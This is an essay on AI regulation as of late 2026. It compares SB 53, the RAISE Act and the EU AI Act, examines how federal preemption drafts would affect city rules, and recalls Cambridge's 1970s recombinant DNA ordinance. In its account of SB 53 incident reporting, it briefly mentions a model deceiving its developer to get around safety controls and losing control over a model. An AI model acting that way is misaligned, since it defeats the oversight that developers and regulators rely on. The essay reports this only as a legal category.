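California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, the first American state law aimed at severe AI risk to do so. It covers general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and it puts the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a plan for assessing catastrophic risk, protecting their models from theft and deciding when to release them. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable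 and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

New York's RAISE Act is similar. The European Union's rules apply from a lower level of computing power and rely less on a company's own plan. The American deadlines and the higher New York penalty in this table come from *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank.

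| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations for "systemic risk" |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report on each new model | Similar, plus filing ownership details with the state | Test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure it against theft |
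| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

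Illinois's legislature passed a third state bill, SB 315, in 2026. It would also make large developers hire outside auditors.

None of these laws requires a company to get a licence before it trains or releases a model. They require companies to report on themselves, because no neighbor is in a position to complain. California also protects employees who report dangers, and an engineer inside the company is the closest equivalent to the Santa Monica resident who lay awake counting beeps.

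The state laws still depend on harm having occurred more than one might expect. California counts the theft of a model, or the loss of control over one, as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured. It also counts a model's deception of its developer to get around safety controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

SB 53 also voids any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, therefore cannot adopt such rules of its own. California took this power away from cities before any is known to have used it, much as Texas barred its cities from regulating driverless cars.

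These laws grew out of state legislation, not local bans. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and SB 53 followed a year later with duties close to what the largest developers had already promised to do. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds the same pattern across the states, in which the most demanding bills failed and more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. CSIS applies Brandeis's image of laboratories to this process, with states rather than cities as the laboratories.

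### How local bans might help

Local bans could still help indirectly, by showing politicians that restricting AI companies is popular. On November 3, 2026, voters favored limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local measures, and Democrats won both chambers of Congress. A week later, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (EconoTimes, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the party planned bills requiring independent tests of advanced AI systems and that its agenda included data centers.

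Local pauses on data centers may have little to do with regulation of AI models. Councils justified the pauses by citing power, water and noise, and Congress could satisfy voters who share those concerns with a law on who pays for new power lines. If it did, the local campaigns would have reduced the pressure for a law on models instead of adding to it.

Local rules also produce evidence about enforcement. New York City's experience showed that a disclosure law fails when each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. SB 53 avoids most of this problem because training computation and revenue are easier to check than how much weight a hiring manager gave a score. It also covers only a handful of companies, so the state knows which websites to check. But California still relies on each developer's own judgment of how dangerous its models are, and New York's experience is a good reason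 to require outside audits. Local rules can't provide evidence about the danger itself, since complaints about scooters don't help estimate how likely a model is to assist a terrorist.

A city might also allow a data center only if the owner submits the models it trains there to safety tests, but the law makes this difficult. Since 1987 the U.S. Supreme Court has held that conditions on a building permit must be connected to the effects of the project, and since 1994 that they must be roughly proportional to those effects. A requirement for quieter fans would easily pass, but a requirement to test models for knowledge of biological weapons probably would not. Even if it did, the developer could train the model at another site.

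Cities have more freedom as customers than as regulators. A city could refuse to buy AI services from any developer that has not published a safety framework. One city's contract is too small to matter to a company with billions in revenue, but hundreds of agencies using the same purchasing terms might get its attention.

### How local bans might get in the way

The opposite worry is that visible harms will draw attention away from severe but hypothetical ones. Legislators have limited time, and a constituent who cannot sleep is more persuasive than an estimate of risk. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senator Ted Cruz canceled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess, saying that child safety came first. Child safety is a serious subject and not a local nuisance, but the decision is a small example of how a harm that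 parents can describe may push a hypothetical one down the agenda.

Attention to AI can grow, though. In 2026, when data center bans spread fastest, House members from both parties produced two detailed proposals on catastrophic risk. Opposition to data centers might even have made other AI bills easier to discuss, but nobody has shown that it did.

The more serious objection is that local rules give the industry a reason to ask for a national law that overrides all state and local regulation. In 2025 House Republicans passed a ten-year ban on state and local regulation of AI as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove it, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. President Trump backed another attempt that November, complaining of a "patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes".

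Trump was counting states, as do most people who make this argument. The R Street Institute also objected to local "meddling," but state legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, so advocates of preemption can make their case without citing an ordinance in Berkeley. If no city had acted, the campaign for a national standard would probably have looked much the same. The texts that Congress considered in 2026 are a better test of whether local rules provoke a backlash, because they show which rules lawmakers wanted to remove.

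### Which city rules the federal proposals would displace

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. Much of it would turn the state frontier laws into federal law. *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, would also bar any "State or political subdivision" from enforcing a law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Cities and counties are political subdivisions, and the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act Section-by-Section Summary*, from the same office, confirms that this provision covers local laws.

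The draft defines development as what a company does before it makes a model available, such as choosing training goals, training the model and testing whether it is safe to release. It leaves in place laws of general application, common law remedies and laws about the use of AI after release. Nearly every city rule on AI falls into one of these groups. For example, New York City's bias audits and the rent software bans regulate use, and a nuisance suit like Santa Monica's relies on general law.

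Zoning should survive for the same reason. A cap of 25 megawatts applies to a building whether it is used to train a chatbot or store photos. If a council banned only "AI training facilities," a developer could argue that the rule specifically regulates model development. Councils that want to stop data centers are therefore safer if they leave AI out of the ordinance.

The clause that displaces laws names states and their political subdivisions, but the exceptions protect only "State law or regulation", so a company might argue that they don't protect city ordinances. This would rarely matter, since an ordinance about use does not regulate development in the first place. It could matter for rules close to the line between development and use, which the Future of Privacy Forum expects to cause disputes. *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, from the center-right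 American Action Forum, also questions where development ends and deployment begins.

The override and the draft's requirement for outside audits of large developers would both expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. Since the audits need not start until a year after the law passes, the country might get only two years of them.

In *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an article for Bloomberg Government, Obernolte and Trahan argued that the risks of AI "don't stop at state lines". This is true of severe risks, and the 0.03 percent figure illustrates the same problem for cities, but it does not follow that states should have to stop regulating them. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call for *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the draft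 would turn a floor under state AI legislation into a ceiling. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, called the draft the best attempt yet at a federal framework but opposed passing it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

The next version moved in that direction. In July the frontier provisions became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the act would stop states and their political subdivisions from imposing new duties on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve general laws, rules on use and deployment, protections for minors, and state rules on what governments buy and use, so a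 city's ban on police face searches looks safe.

The bill also resembles nuisance law more than its subject suggests. An outside auditor would judge whether a very large developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. A judge in a nuisance case also weighs harm against benefit, but with evidence of harm that has already happened. The auditor would have to estimate both the risk and the benefits, and the bill would shield auditors from almost all lawsuits if they were wrong.

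*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill text published by Trahan's office, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and renewal would require a new finding. The company could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. An order would normally also cover modified versions of the model.

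The Secretary's power to halt a model is the closest the proposals come to the injunction against Waymo, since both stop an activity quickly on incomplete evidence. Judge Phillips had sworn statements from people who had lost sleep, and the order covered two addresses for 18 days. The Secretary could halt a model nationwide, but might have to rely on laboratory tests and a forecast.

A fixed threshold can go out of date, as city caps on e-scooters do. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and lets the Commerce Department raise that threshold, but the summary mentions no power to lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computation, the law would not cover them.

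Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Cruz have been negotiating a different bill. Stan, drawing on a Reuters report, says it would impose a duty of care requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some unsafe models, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The draft would override state AI laws, but the negotiators had not published a text by mid-September, so its effect on cities was unknown.

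It is also unclear whether the Democrats who take control of Congress in January 2027 would keep state laws that are stronger than the federal one, as critics of the June draft want. The Reuters account of their plans identified no specific bill.

| Proposal | What it would displace | City rules on using AI | Data center zoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | State and local regulation of AI for ten years | Mostly displaced | Probably safe |
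| House draft, June 2026 | State and local laws on model development, for three years | Mostly safe | Safe unless the rule singles out AI training |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New state and local duties on developers about catastrophic risk | Safe | Safe |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws | Unknown | Unknown |
| Democrats' plans for 2027 | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided, though data centers are on the agenda |

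The 2025 moratorium might have ended New York City's bias audits and many of the rent software bans. The two House texts of 2026 would leave almost every existing local rule alone and override state laws instead. So far, local bans have not provoked the backlash that people feared. The state laws written for severe dangers are most at risk, and a national law would have to be at least as strong to justify losing them.

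### Cambridge and recombinant DNA

One American city did regulate a danger that nobody could see, the possible escape of genetically altered bacteria. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, often inside fast-multiplying bacteria, and some feared that these bacteria might escape and spread disease. Leading scientists called for a pause on certain experiments in 1974 and met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to discuss precautions. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) published safety guidelines that ranked laboratories from P1 to P4 by how tightly they contained their organisms.

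Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, the second-strictest containment level, in an old biology building in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Several Harvard scientists, including the biologist Ruth Hubbard and the Nobel laureate George Wald, objected, and critics pointed out that the building had ants. A local newspaper took up the story. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who liked confronting Harvard, held public hearings, and in July 1976 the council asked for a three-month halt to P3 and P4 experiments in the city. Harvard and MIT complied, and the council later extended the pause.

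The city manager then appointed the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, made up of residents who did not do this kind of research. A heating-oil dealer chaired it, and the other members included a nurse, a physician, a structural engineer and a university teacher of policy. They met for months, spent more than 100 hours on the subject and questioned scientists on both sides. In January 1977 they unanimously recommended that P3 research go ahead with more safeguards than the NIH required.

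The council passed the ordinance in February. It banned P4 work and set up a city committee to oversee the rest. Laboratories had to train their staff and check whether altered organisms were surviving outside the experiment. The ordinance also applied the NIH guidelines to every laboratory, including private ones, whereas the federal rules covered only institutions with federal money.

Cambridge's ordinance on recombinant DNA research is the best evidence that a city can handle a technical, invisible and uncertain risk. After a pause of about seven months, the city adopted a rule that the universities could work under. Several other towns adopted their own rules, and New York and Maryland passed state laws. Congress debated national bills in 1977 and 1978, and whether they should override local rules, but passed none. In 1981 Cambridge added rules for large-scale and commercial work, and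 the city later became one of the world's main centers of biotechnology. Harvard and MIT were surely the main reason, but the ordinance evidently did not drive companies away.

The city, however, acted two weeks after the NIH and borrowed most of the agency's technical standards. By the five questions, the case also suits local regulation better than a frontier model would. Residents could not perceive the danger, but the laboratories were at known addresses, the city had its ordinary power to protect health, and neither Harvard nor MIT could move to the next town. People in Cambridge also expected to be the first to fall ill if something escaped, so their share of the risk was far greater than their share of the population.

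The feared epidemic never came, and the NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978, so nobody knows whether the review board would have caught a real hazard. But the board showed that people with no training in a field can learn enough in a few months to question experts and write sensible rules.

San Francisco could try something similar with the AI developers based there. SB 53 would prevent the city from making the results binding, and much of the computing takes place in other states, so a board could not inspect a model the way Cambridge's board members could walk through a laboratory. The board could still hold hearings, invite the companies' critics and employees, and publish its findings, though the companies could decline to take part.
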